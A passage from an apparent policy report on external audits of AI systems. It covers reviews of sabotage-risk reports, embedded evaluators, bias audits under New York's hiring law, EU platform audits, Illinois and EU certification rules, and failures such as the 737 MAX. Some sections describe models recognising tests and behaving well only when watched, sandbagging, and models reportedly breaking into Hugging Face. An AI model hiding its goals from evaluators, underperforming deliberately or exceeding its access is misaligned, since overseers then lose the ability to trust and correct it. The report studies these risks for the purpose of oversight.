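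The second review, of Claude Opus 4.6, was more critical. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again accepted the main conclusion, that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found significant issues in the reasoning behind it. Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of what the model could do on its own was a small survey of its employees. METR was also uncertain about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. Anthropic had not said what kind or frequency of misbehaviour would count as evidence of such goals, so METR had no agreed standard to apply.

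METR read the five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version and found that they had little influence on METR's conclusions. It also marked the places where private answers from Anthropic had led it to drop or downgrade an objection. Readers can therefore see where those answers made a difference, though they cannot check the answers.

METR added that its confidence was based partly on Claude Opus 4.6 having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but an auditor advising on whether to release a model will not have it.

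### Auditors inside the company

Both reviews started from documents Anthropic had written. In an embedded assessment, by contrast, outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two such assessments. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

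The visit to OpenAI shows how little physical access can guarantee. The evaluators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Neither visit lasted the months that AAL-2 requires.

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results useful. An evaluator who sits in the office but sees only what the company selects gets little evidence. To get more, the evaluator needs to choose what to examine, follow up surprises and publish unwelcome results. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive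 details but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would say whether anything removed affected their conclusions.

### Models that suspect a test

Even an auditor with full access may struggle to evaluate a model that can tell when it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a deceptive model with this ability could behave well during an evaluation and differently afterwards. METR raised this problem as one of its main objections to Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6. It said Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial scenarios, including traps that gave the model an apparent chance to misbehave unseen, without analysing in depth whether the model recognised them as artificial.

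A model may be suspicious without behaving differently because of it. To check, an auditor would want to compare runs in which the model was suspicious with runs in which it was not, but there may be few of the second kind. If a model voiced suspicion in 950 of 1,000 runs, only 50 would be left for comparison, and those might be unusual in other ways.

Auditors can read a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, much of what researchers know about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, comes from reading such reasoning. IAPS warns that this method may not last, because competition could push developers towards models whose reasoning people cannot read. Apollo Research wants evaluators to have access to models' internals, where signs of suspicion or deception might appear even if the model writes nothing down.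 Records of real use can also help, because the model was not being tested, but they come too late to inform a decision about release.

### What companies do with the findings

In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and colleagues reviewed 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 findings about frontier models, of which 211 pointed to a credible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer. For 154 (86%) of the 179 that met their criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response.

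The 86% may include warnings about problems that companies fixed quietly. The researchers counted a response only if the company publicly described a specific measure, such as a new safeguard, and explicitly linked it to the finding. Brundage and colleagues cite cases in which government testers in Britain and the United States found faults that developers corrected before release. But nobody outside a company can tell whether it has quietly fixed a problem, which matters to a customer deciding whether to rely on the product. Documented government responses were only slightly more common. Casper and colleagues found that 40 of the 211 hazards had some documented influence on policy, and only one led to binding action.

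*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* objects to the whole approach because it lets companies carry on until an outsider proves that a system is dangerous. The essay quotes the UK AI Security Institute's statement that its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety. The objection is strongest for the most dangerous models, where a missed fault could be catastrophic and passing a test is weak evidence of safety. It is weaker for the CV-screening product, whose faults an auditor can measure and the vendor can correct. The customer that asked for the audit could require the vendor to answer each finding in writing by a fixed date, and could pay the auditor to retest the product.

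## Laws and agreements that require external audits, and their results so far

New York City was the first government to require independent audits of commercial hiring software, but its law does not make anyone act on the findings. *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". Since July 2023, an employer in the city may use an automated tool to screen applicants, or staff seeking promotion, only if an auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

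### The impact ratio

The auditor compares men with women, racial and ethnic groups with each other, and combinations of the two, such as Black women with white men. If the tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose the CV-screening product passes 400 of 1,000 men and 270 of 900 women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75.

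US agencies that enforce discrimination law generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.3, has complied and can keep using the product. But publishing such a ratio also gives regulators and rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination case, which could cost the employer far more than the city's fines for not publishing.

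If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates what share of each group scored above the median of the whole sample. This can hide a large gap among the top scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 500 of each score above the median, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 200 applicants, and 130 of those are men, the ratio of interview rates is 70 ÷ 130, or 0.54. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) criticises the required measures for failing to represent how employers use these tools.

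### Audits that nobody can find

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports on a search of 391 employers' websites in autumn 2023. The search was done by 155 students acting as job seekers, who spent up to half an hour on each employer. The researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both.

The other employers may not have broken the law. About a third of them had no openings in New York at the time, and the sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates. The law also covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer judges this for itself, so two companies could use the same CV-screening product and only one need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers'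 emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. When a report is missing, an outsider cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has an exempt one, or is breaking the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

The results that employers did publish were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors told researchers in a companion project that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Before the study began, one employer had taken down a report with two low ratios. Wright and colleagues cannot prove that employers hide bad results, but the law gives employers a strong incentive to do so.

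Gerchick and colleagues later collected 44 reports containing 116 audits and found that 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This result and the earlier one conflict less than they seem to, because Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios. One report can contain dozens of ratios, so the nine low ones they found could have come from as many as nine of their 13 distinct reports.

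### What the numbers leave out

In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Even a few such gaps can change the result. Suppose that 100 more people applied through the CV-screening product without stating their sex, and that all of them were women. If *s* of the *n* applicants known to be women passed and *x* applicants are unknown, the true selection rate for women lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*), which here is between 270/1,000 and 370/1,000. Dividing by the men's 40% gives an impact ratio between 0.68 and 0.93, so missing data for 5% of applicants is enough to leave it unclear whether the product meets the four-fifths rule.

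Using the same method, the researchers calculated that 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption behind this figure is unlikely to hold. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure would be 28%.

Some audits used test data instead of data from real applicants, which the law allows when there is too little historical data. In some cases the auditor produced the scores with a random number generator, which gives roughly equal scores for every group regardless of what the tool does.

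For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts about why the audits were so weak. One cause was that the law puts the duty on the employer, while the vendor often has the data. Auditors had to press vendors for it, and confidentiality agreements made it harder to get. One auditor said the city's guidance on choosing data was so loose that anyone acting in bad faith could easily pick records that gave excellent results. Another described a client that had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women. Some employers had a different department do the audit and called it independent.

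Interviewees also described some benefits. Some clients opened up their data once early results suggested a problem, and one auditor said the process got companies to start thinking about responsible AI. Another described the law as a poor first attempt that would make later ones better. Auditors have a commercial interest in more such laws, but this one did produce the first public figures on how hiring tools treat different groups.

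### A regulator waiting for complaints

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department responsible for enforcement relied on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

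The department had also checked 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors and the way employers published the results. All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers with published audits, so neither check could have included an employer that had published nothing.

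Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, report that the city accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The city refused to investigate why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations without them. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but a department that waits for complaints and does not receive most of them would be unlikely to see any.

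### Yearly audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company meets its duties in areas such as illegal content, advertising and the protection of children. Some of these duties concern recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees. The European Commission designates the companies that the rule covers and receives their audit reports, which the companies must also publish. All 19 companies in the first round published their reports in late 2024.

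Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that 19 platforms received a negative opinion in the second round of audits in 2025, and only two did better. KPMG (2026), which audits platforms itself, reports that 6% of opinions were negative, down from 11% the year before, and 79% were positive. Both can be right if KPMG counted opinions on individual duties and one failed duty made a platform's overall opinion negative. In that case, most platforms failed a few duties and passed the great majority.

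The first DSA audits were often easy to pass. Three large accounting firms, KPMG, EY and Deloitte, did 17 of the first 19. Holznagel read most of the reports for *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) and found that the auditors rarely stated what the law required of the companies they audited. In its audit of Facebook, EY used the text of each duty as its criterion, added Facebook's own definition of words such as "promptly" where there was one, and agreed in its contract not to interpret the law. EY was therefore checking Facebook's compliance with Facebook's own interpretation of the law.

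EY also gave no conclusion on 14 of the provisions for Facebook, because the Commission was investigating the company and might have evidence that EY had not seen. Holznagel points out that the DSA contains no such exemption, and that an extra check would be most useful for these duties. The large audit firms stated that they gave no assurance about the design, operation or monitoring of recommender algorithms.

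The auditors' methods partly explain this. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors handled the same algorithm-related duties at YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. The auditors followed a general assurance standard and used techniques from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents, interviewing managers and repeating a procedure to see whether it works. These techniques suit accounting systems, where a control that works today will probably work tomorrow, but they are less suited to recommender systems, which behave differently for each user.

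Earlier research that Solarova and colleagues cite shows that such methods can miss false explanations. TikTok tells users why it has shown them a video. For 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented, it said that the user had commented on similar videos. An auditor who checked only that TikTok offers explanations would have approved the feature, but anyone with a test account could have found that some of the explanations were false. Solarova and colleagues want auditors to simulate users on a large scale and record what the platform does.

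### The auditor that X replaced

X hired FTI Consulting for its first audit, and FTI was much tougher than the accounting firms. It gave an opinion on X's duties to manage the risks its service creates for society, even though the Commission was already investigating how X managed those risks. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that FTI was the only first-round auditor to give a negative opinion on these duties. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation and advertising contributed to the risks. X also claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but never produced it.

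X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, saying that the Commission might reach a different view. X then hired another firm, BDO, for the second round. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors in many cases to give no opinion on a duty the Commission is investigating, and BDO followed that advice. Changing auditors is legal, and some other EU audit rules require it periodically. But X's choice is hard to see as routine, because only one other platform, AliExpress, changed auditors, and X could have predicted that BDO would give no opinion on duties under investigation.

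### Why some audits revealed more than others

FTI audited X and EY audited Facebook under the same law, with very different results. X may have complied less than Facebook, but FTI also did things that EY did not, such as using readability tests with a stated benchmark to judge whether X's terms of service were clear. A regulator could make this standard practice by requiring every auditor to explain in writing how it interprets each duty and to give an opinion on every one, including those the regulator is investigating. According to Albert, the Commission had not formally addressed the missing opinions by the end of 2025.

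New York's law produced audits that are easier to compare than those under the DSA. Its impact ratio is crude, but every auditor had to report it, so Gerchick and colleagues could combine audits from 11 firms and calculate how much the missing data mattered. DSA audits can't be combined this way because they run to hundreds of pages and each platform defines its own terms. The DSA is much clearer about who needs an audit. The Commission names the platforms, so a missing report would be obvious, whereas New York lets each employer decide whether the law applies.

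The DSA also requires platforms to publish a response to their audits, which is how the public knows that X refused to follow FTI's advice. New York does not require this of employers. Even the weaker DSA reports revealed some standards that platforms had set for themselves. Facebook treats 72 hours as "timely" for handling complaints, and it considers that a user breaks the rules "frequently" only if they do so at least seven times in a year. Holznagel considers the second standard surprisingly lenient. Disclosing these standards is useful even if the auditor doesn't judge them, because outsiders can now argue about them.

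### Illinois's audits of frontier developers

Illinois is the first US state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers. Its Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, and the governor signed it in July 2026. The table compares it with the two older laws.

| | New York City | EU Digital Services Act | Illinois SB 315 |
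|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Employers that judge their own tool to be covered | Platforms that the Commission designates | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| What the auditor checks | Impact ratios, with no pass mark | The DSA's duties, often as the platform defines them | Whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, and its internal controls and governance |
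| Who receives the full report | No public body has to | The Commission | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general |
| What the public sees | A summary on the employer's website | The report, sometimes with redactions | A summary and a redacted report |
| What follows a bad result | Nothing under this law | The auditor recommends changes and the platform publishes a response | The auditor identifies material deviations and recommends changes where appropriate |

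The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315* (2026). The law firm Cooley gives 1 January 2028 as the date for the whole law, but later in the same guide it says audits are required from that date, or from 90 days after a company first qualifies. Developers must therefore follow the Act for a year before the audit requirement begins. They have 30 days after receiving each audit report to publish their versions and send the full text to the state.

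Illinois has avoided New York's largest mistake by basing coverage on computing power and revenue, which are much harder to dispute than how heavily a recruiter relies on a score. Large developers must also file disclosure statements with the state, so officials will know whose reports to expect. The full report goes to officials who can act on it. What the public sees will depend more on the developer's redactions, because the Act exempts some of the information from freedom-of-information requests.

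The criteria are closer to those of the DSA audits. The Act requires each large developer to publish and follow a safety framework that sets thresholds for catastrophic risk. An auditor can check whether the developer assessed a model before releasing it or putting it to significant use inside the company, as the Act requires. But the developer chooses the thresholds, and could pass the audit by setting them so high that no model ever reaches them, much as Facebook passed on its own definition of "promptly". The Act also requires developers to describe how they use national and international standards, so a determined auditor could compare the thresholds with those standards.

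### Outside tests in Europe and a bill in Congress

Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must have qualified independent evaluators test any model that poses systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. A developer is exempt if it can show that the model is at least as safe as another that has already gone through the process. It is also exempt if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

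The second exception is realistic because there are few evaluators, but it weakens the requirement most where expertise is scarcest. These evaluations also cannot replace an Illinois audit, which examines the company instead of the model. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025.

The FRONTIER Act (House bill 9925), now before Congress, would require the largest AI companies to undergo independent audits. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the company supports that part of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time the company has backed a federal mandate for outside assessment. The bill has support from both parties but has not become law.

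### The White House accord

The voluntary accord of September 2026 will probably produce audits sooner than any of these laws. It had no deadlines until early December, when the six signatories agreed on dates with a White House task force. By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance, according to Stan.

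None of these five commitments involves publishing the auditor's findings or giving them to a regulator. As under the Illinois law, the auditor will check standards that the company writes for itself, but here no statute specifies what those standards must cover.

The deadlines also let each company hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit against. The auditor could use that month to point out gaps in the draft standards, which might improve them considerably, but it would then be judging the company by rules it had helped to write.

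## Certification and conformity assessment

A certifier works from a named standard that existed before the company hired the certifier, but an auditor under the White House accord does not have to.

If the CV-screening vendor wants to assure 200 customers that its product treats men and women alike, it can send them a certificate instead of a long audit report. The certificate lists the product and version, the standard, the certifier and an expiry date in a few lines. A customer can look up the standard to learn what the certifier checked. The result is only pass or fail, so a product that barely passed looks the same as one that passed easily. Unlike most audit reports, a certificate expires. The vendor then has to go through the check again, and the certifier can withdraw the certificate sooner if the product stops meeting the standard.

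An expiry date on a certificate is useless if the certifier renews it without rechecking. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites and promised to recheck each site every year. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged it with skipping more than 1,000 of those checks between 2006 and 2013.

### Products and management systems

A certifier would test the CV-screening product by running CVs through it and comparing the results with limits set in a standard. If the vendor wanted its management system certified instead, the certifier would examine how the company makes decisions about AI, regardless of what the product does.

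ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how a company manages AI. It requires the company to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, carry out internal audits and have senior management review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must explain why it has left any out. The certifier first reads the documents, then checks records and interviews staff to see whether the company does what the documents describe. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

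A company can meet the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 and still sell a faulty system. Suppose a vendor of CV-screening software lists the risk that its product marks down women who took career breaks, and decides to test for this once a year with 100 CVs from men and 100 from women. If the product passes 40% of men and 30% of women, a standard significance test on so few CVs would miss that gap about two times in three. When that happens, the vendor records that it found no problem, and management reviews the result. The certifier sees that the vendor identified the risk, ran the test and held the review on time. The standard doesn't specify how many CVs to test or how large a gap is too large, and the certifier doesn't have to test the software itself.

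Several of the largest suppliers have certificates. Amazon Web Services obtained one in 2024, which at first covered four of its AI services, and Anthropic followed in January 2025. Microsoft and Google have certificates for some of their products. The standard's spread among smaller vendors is much harder to measure, because many competing certifiers issue certificates and companies mostly announce their own. Workday, which sells hiring software, obtained one in 2025. That year, a federal judge let applicants aged 40 and over bring a collective action alleging that the software had discriminated against them. The certificate covers how Workday manages AI, so it doesn't show whether the software discriminated against those applicants.

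Management-system certificates can still be useful. In a 2005 paper on ISO 14001, a similar standard for environmental management, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found that certified American facilities complied better with air-pollution law than uncertified ones, after accounting for the kinds of facility that seek certification. Nobody has yet shown the same for AI certification.

### The EU procedure step by step

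The EU AI Act sets requirements for the product and also requires the vendor to have a quality management system. This system must include written procedures for design, testing and handling incidents.

Many of the Act's product requirements are broad. For example, it calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. The Commission asks two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. It then checks whether each standard reflects the law and, if so, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. A vendor that follows a cited standard gains a presumption of conformity: authorities must assume its product meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A vendor may ignore the standard but must then prove compliance another way.

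Next, a vendor of hiring software carries out the conformity assessment without outside involvement, using the internal control procedure in Annex VI of the Act. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act, examines its technical documentation to decide whether the product complies, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the product match the documentation. The vendor then signs an EU declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark (in digital form for software), and registers the product in an EU database. It must keep the documentation for ten years. A false declaration can lead to a fine, but no authority has to review the documentation before the product goes on sale.

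Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and documentation. It can demand access to the training and test data, and can run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. As a last resort, it can examine the model, including its parameters. Most outside evaluators of frontier models get far less access. The certificate lasts up to four years for the uses listed in Annex III and up to five for AI in regulated products, but the notified body can suspend or withdraw it before it expires.

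A substantial modification requires a new assessment under either procedure. Under Annex VII, the provider must report any change that might affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether the system needs a new assessment. Under Annex VI, the provider makes that decision itself and carries out any new assessment.

| Kind of system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education, policing and most other uses listed in Annex III | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
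| Biometrics, such as facial recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires | 2 August 2028 |

### Why hiring vendors may assess themselves

Of the eight areas in Annex III, only biometrics currently involves notified bodies, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus. The preamble to the AI Act gives two reasons for letting providers in the other areas assess themselves: Europe's certifiers have experience mainly with product safety, and the risks in these areas are of a different kind. A body that tests lifts, for example, may not know how to test for discrimination. The preamble presents the arrangement as suitable for an initial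 phase.

Article 43 of the Act, which Springlex reproduces, lets the Commission require notified bodies to assess systems in the other seven areas. The Commission must consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The capacity condition could delay the change for a long time, since few firms will learn to assess hiring software while vendors have no reason to hire them. But the expertise may be less scarce than the lawmakers assumed, since at least 11 firms have audited hiring tools under New York's law, despite its many faults.

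The advantages of self-assessment are that the vendor knows the product best and can repeat the assessment whenever it releases an update, without waiting for an outside body or paying its fees. These advantages matter most to small companies, for which the Omnibus also provides a simplified documentation form. The Omnibus also confirms that adding AI to a regulated product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to use a notified body. If the law on that product allows self-assessment, the manufacturer can still choose it, provided it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

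### Later dates and missing standards

The rules will now start 16 months later than planned for Annex III uses and 12 months later than planned for AI in regulated products. The preamble to the Omnibus attributes the delays to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

A vendor that sells the first copy of a product to a private employer before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same design without a conformity assessment until it makes a significant change to that design. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch early and then avoid major changes, including changes that would make the product fairer.

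The standards are very late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026. Only one, EN 18286, has taken effect. It was adopted on 12 July 2026 and entered into force as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. EN 18286 covers the quality management system, so a vendor of hiring software that follows it gets a presumption that its procedures are sound, but not that its product is accurate or fair. For such software, it is therefore hard to accept the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that "This standard changes everything."

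The risk management standard was still a draft in May 2026, when the standards bodies sent it to their members for comment (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). iTeh Standards lists publication dates of 12 January 2027 for the cybersecurity standard (*prEN 18282*) and 30 May 2027 for the logging standard (*prEN 18229-1*). The Commission must then review each standard. If that takes three months, as it did for EN 18286, vendors will have about three months to apply the logging standard before the rules start.

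The standards bodies have accepted some loss of quality to try to publish standards sooner. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets them skip the final vote on a draft if the first round of consultation goes well. They then leave any comments from that round for the next version. The first version may therefore contain faults that experts have already pointed out, and vendors that follow it will still have the presumption of conformity once the Commission cites it.

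There is also a dispute over who writes the standards, which will settle questions that lawmakers left open, such as how a vendor should test for bias. According to the European Ombudsman, a complaint to its office followed exchanges with the Commission about the transparency rules for the standards bodies and the mix of experts on the committee. In November 2026 the ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

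According to the European Parliament note, the Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. The laboratory in the hiring case can sign the code of practice, but it would gain the presumption of conformity only by complying with a harmonised standard.

Notified bodies are behind schedule too. After the deal on the Omnibus, Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned that designation for AI might not begin until early 2027. It expects bottlenecks and predicted a "failed implementation" for medical devices if policy does not change. Its members would like a simpler route to designation, but they also know how long the process took under earlier product laws. As a stopgap, the Omnibus allows bodies already approved under certain product laws to assess the AI in those products if they have shown the necessary competence and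 independence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

The stopgap does not cover biometric systems. A vendor that finishes a new facial-recognition product in December 2027 may have no lawful way to sell it if by then there are no harmonised standards to follow, no designated body to hire, and no specifications issued by the Commission.

### What buyers gain from a certificate

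*AI Certification* (2021), by Peter Cihon, Moritz Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, sets out the economic case for certification. A developer knows how carefully it built a system, but buyers and the people the system affects cannot see this. Certification can give them some of this information and so reward developers for taking care. The argument builds on George Akerlof's 1970 paper about used cars, which showed how sellers of good products can leave a market when buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones.

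Suppose half of all CV-screening products are fair and worth $30,000 a year to an employer, and the other half are unfair and worth $10,000. An employer that cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, $20,000. If a fair product costs $25,000 a year to supply, its vendor loses money and leaves the market, and only the unfair products remain. If the vendor can prove its product is fair with a certificate that costs $3,000 a year, it can charge up to $30,000 and earn up to $2,000 in profit. But if vendors of unfair products can buy the same certificate, employers will again pay at most $20,000, and the fair vendor will leave, having also paid for the certificate. For this reason, governments often accredit certifiers, and California's SB 813 provides for state-designated assessors.

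Certificates could also help people who sue for discrimination. In American cases, an employer can defend a hiring practice that disadvantages women if it shows a business need for the practice. The applicant must then identify an alternative that would meet the need with less harm. In *Towards an AI Accountability Policy*, Grabowicz, Byrne and colleagues (2023) observe that applicants can hardly ever do this because they don't know what alternatives exist. They propose a public registry of AI systems, grouped by use, with certificates based on standard measures. A rejected applicant could check whether a rival product screened CVs as well with a smaller gap between men and women. They also expect developers to compete on these measures, as carmakers do on safety.

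The market argument is weaker for hiring software than for cars, because a driver benefits from a safer car, while an employer may not see the benefit of fairer software. The employer interviews the unsuitable candidates its software selects but never meets the good ones it rejects. It may therefore pay nothing extra for a fair product unless the law requires one or it fears a lawsuit.

### Changing models and empty marks

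A certificate lasts for years, but Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. Cihon and colleagues anticipated this problem and recommended that certification programmes emphasise criteria of lasting value, such as ethics training for developers, and revise the technical criteria as the technology changes. However, the lasting criteria are mostly about management, so a certificate may stay valid for three years because it covers little about the product. A product certificate that lapses with each major update would give buyers more information, but vendors would have to pay for certification far more often.

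Standard measures can also become targets, because developers quickly tailor their systems to a public benchmark, as Grabowicz and colleagues point out. If every certifier used the same 1,000 CVs, vendors would soon have products that treated those 1,000 people fairly but might not treat other applicants fairly.

A mark can even make buyers worse off if it is easy to get. A 2011 study by the economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without it. Dubious sites had more to gain from a seal than honest ones did. Sites with a seal from BBBOnline, whose requirements were somewhat stricter, did better. This supports the economists' condition that bad sellers must find the certificate hard to obtain. Annex VI does not meet that condition, because every vendor that wants to sell hiring software in the EU will carry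 the same CE mark based on its own assessment.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, but it may delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's employees, who act on its behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the US transportation department's inspector general. The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

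A congressional committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had made its MCAS software much more powerful during development and that key FAA officials had not known. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to the software and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived potential undue pressure.

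The FAA had relied on delegation for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation alone does not explain the disaster. The agency lost track of a change to the product, and the employees it depended on reported to managers who had a deadline to meet. Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the employees who do delegated work and by setting penalties for managers who interfere with them.

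A vendor assessing its own hiring software under Annex VI of the EU AI Act has more freedom than Boeing had. The FAA kept some of the certification work, supervised what it delegated to Boeing and could take any of it back, whereas nobody supervises the vendor's assessment before the sale. One faulty score does far less harm than a faulty aircraft, which is a reasonable argument for lighter rules. But a fault in the vendor's assessment could last much longer, because wrongly rejecting an applicant doesn't trigger an investigation as every airliner crash does.

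### The PIP breast implants

The German notified body TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) and the design of its breast implants, which carried the CE mark. From about 2001, PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants.

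TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008 and announced all of them in advance. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. The inspectors did not test the implants or examine the company's business records, which could have shown that PIP was buying far too little of the approved gel. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence of a problem. New EU rules on medical devices, adopted the same year, require unannounced audits at least once every five years.

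The approval failed because TÜV Rheinland had checked PIP's paperwork and procedures but not what was in the implants. Immature standards were not to blame, since the approved design specified the right gel. Moving hiring software from Annex VI to Annex VII would therefore achieve little if notified bodies worked the same way. Annex VII lets them test a system and requires periodic audits, but it does not mention surprise visits.

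The CV-screening vendor could commit a similar fraud more easily than PIP did. It could show the notified body a product built on an expensive language model, then run a cheaper one for customers. To catch this, the notified body could send test CVs through an ordinary customer's account or ask to see the vendor's bills from the laboratory.

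## Who qualifies, pays and checks the auditors

A vendor chooses and pays its notified body, so one that secretly tested the vendor's product would risk being replaced next time by a more lenient one. Most external auditors have the same conflict of interest. Suppose an audit firm charges the vendor $50,000 a year and hopes to keep the contract for five more years. It could lose $250,000 by reporting that the product scores women lower, but would lose nothing by keeping quiet unless somebody repeated its work. Even if every auditor is honest, a vendor can choose the one whose methods are least likely to find a problem.

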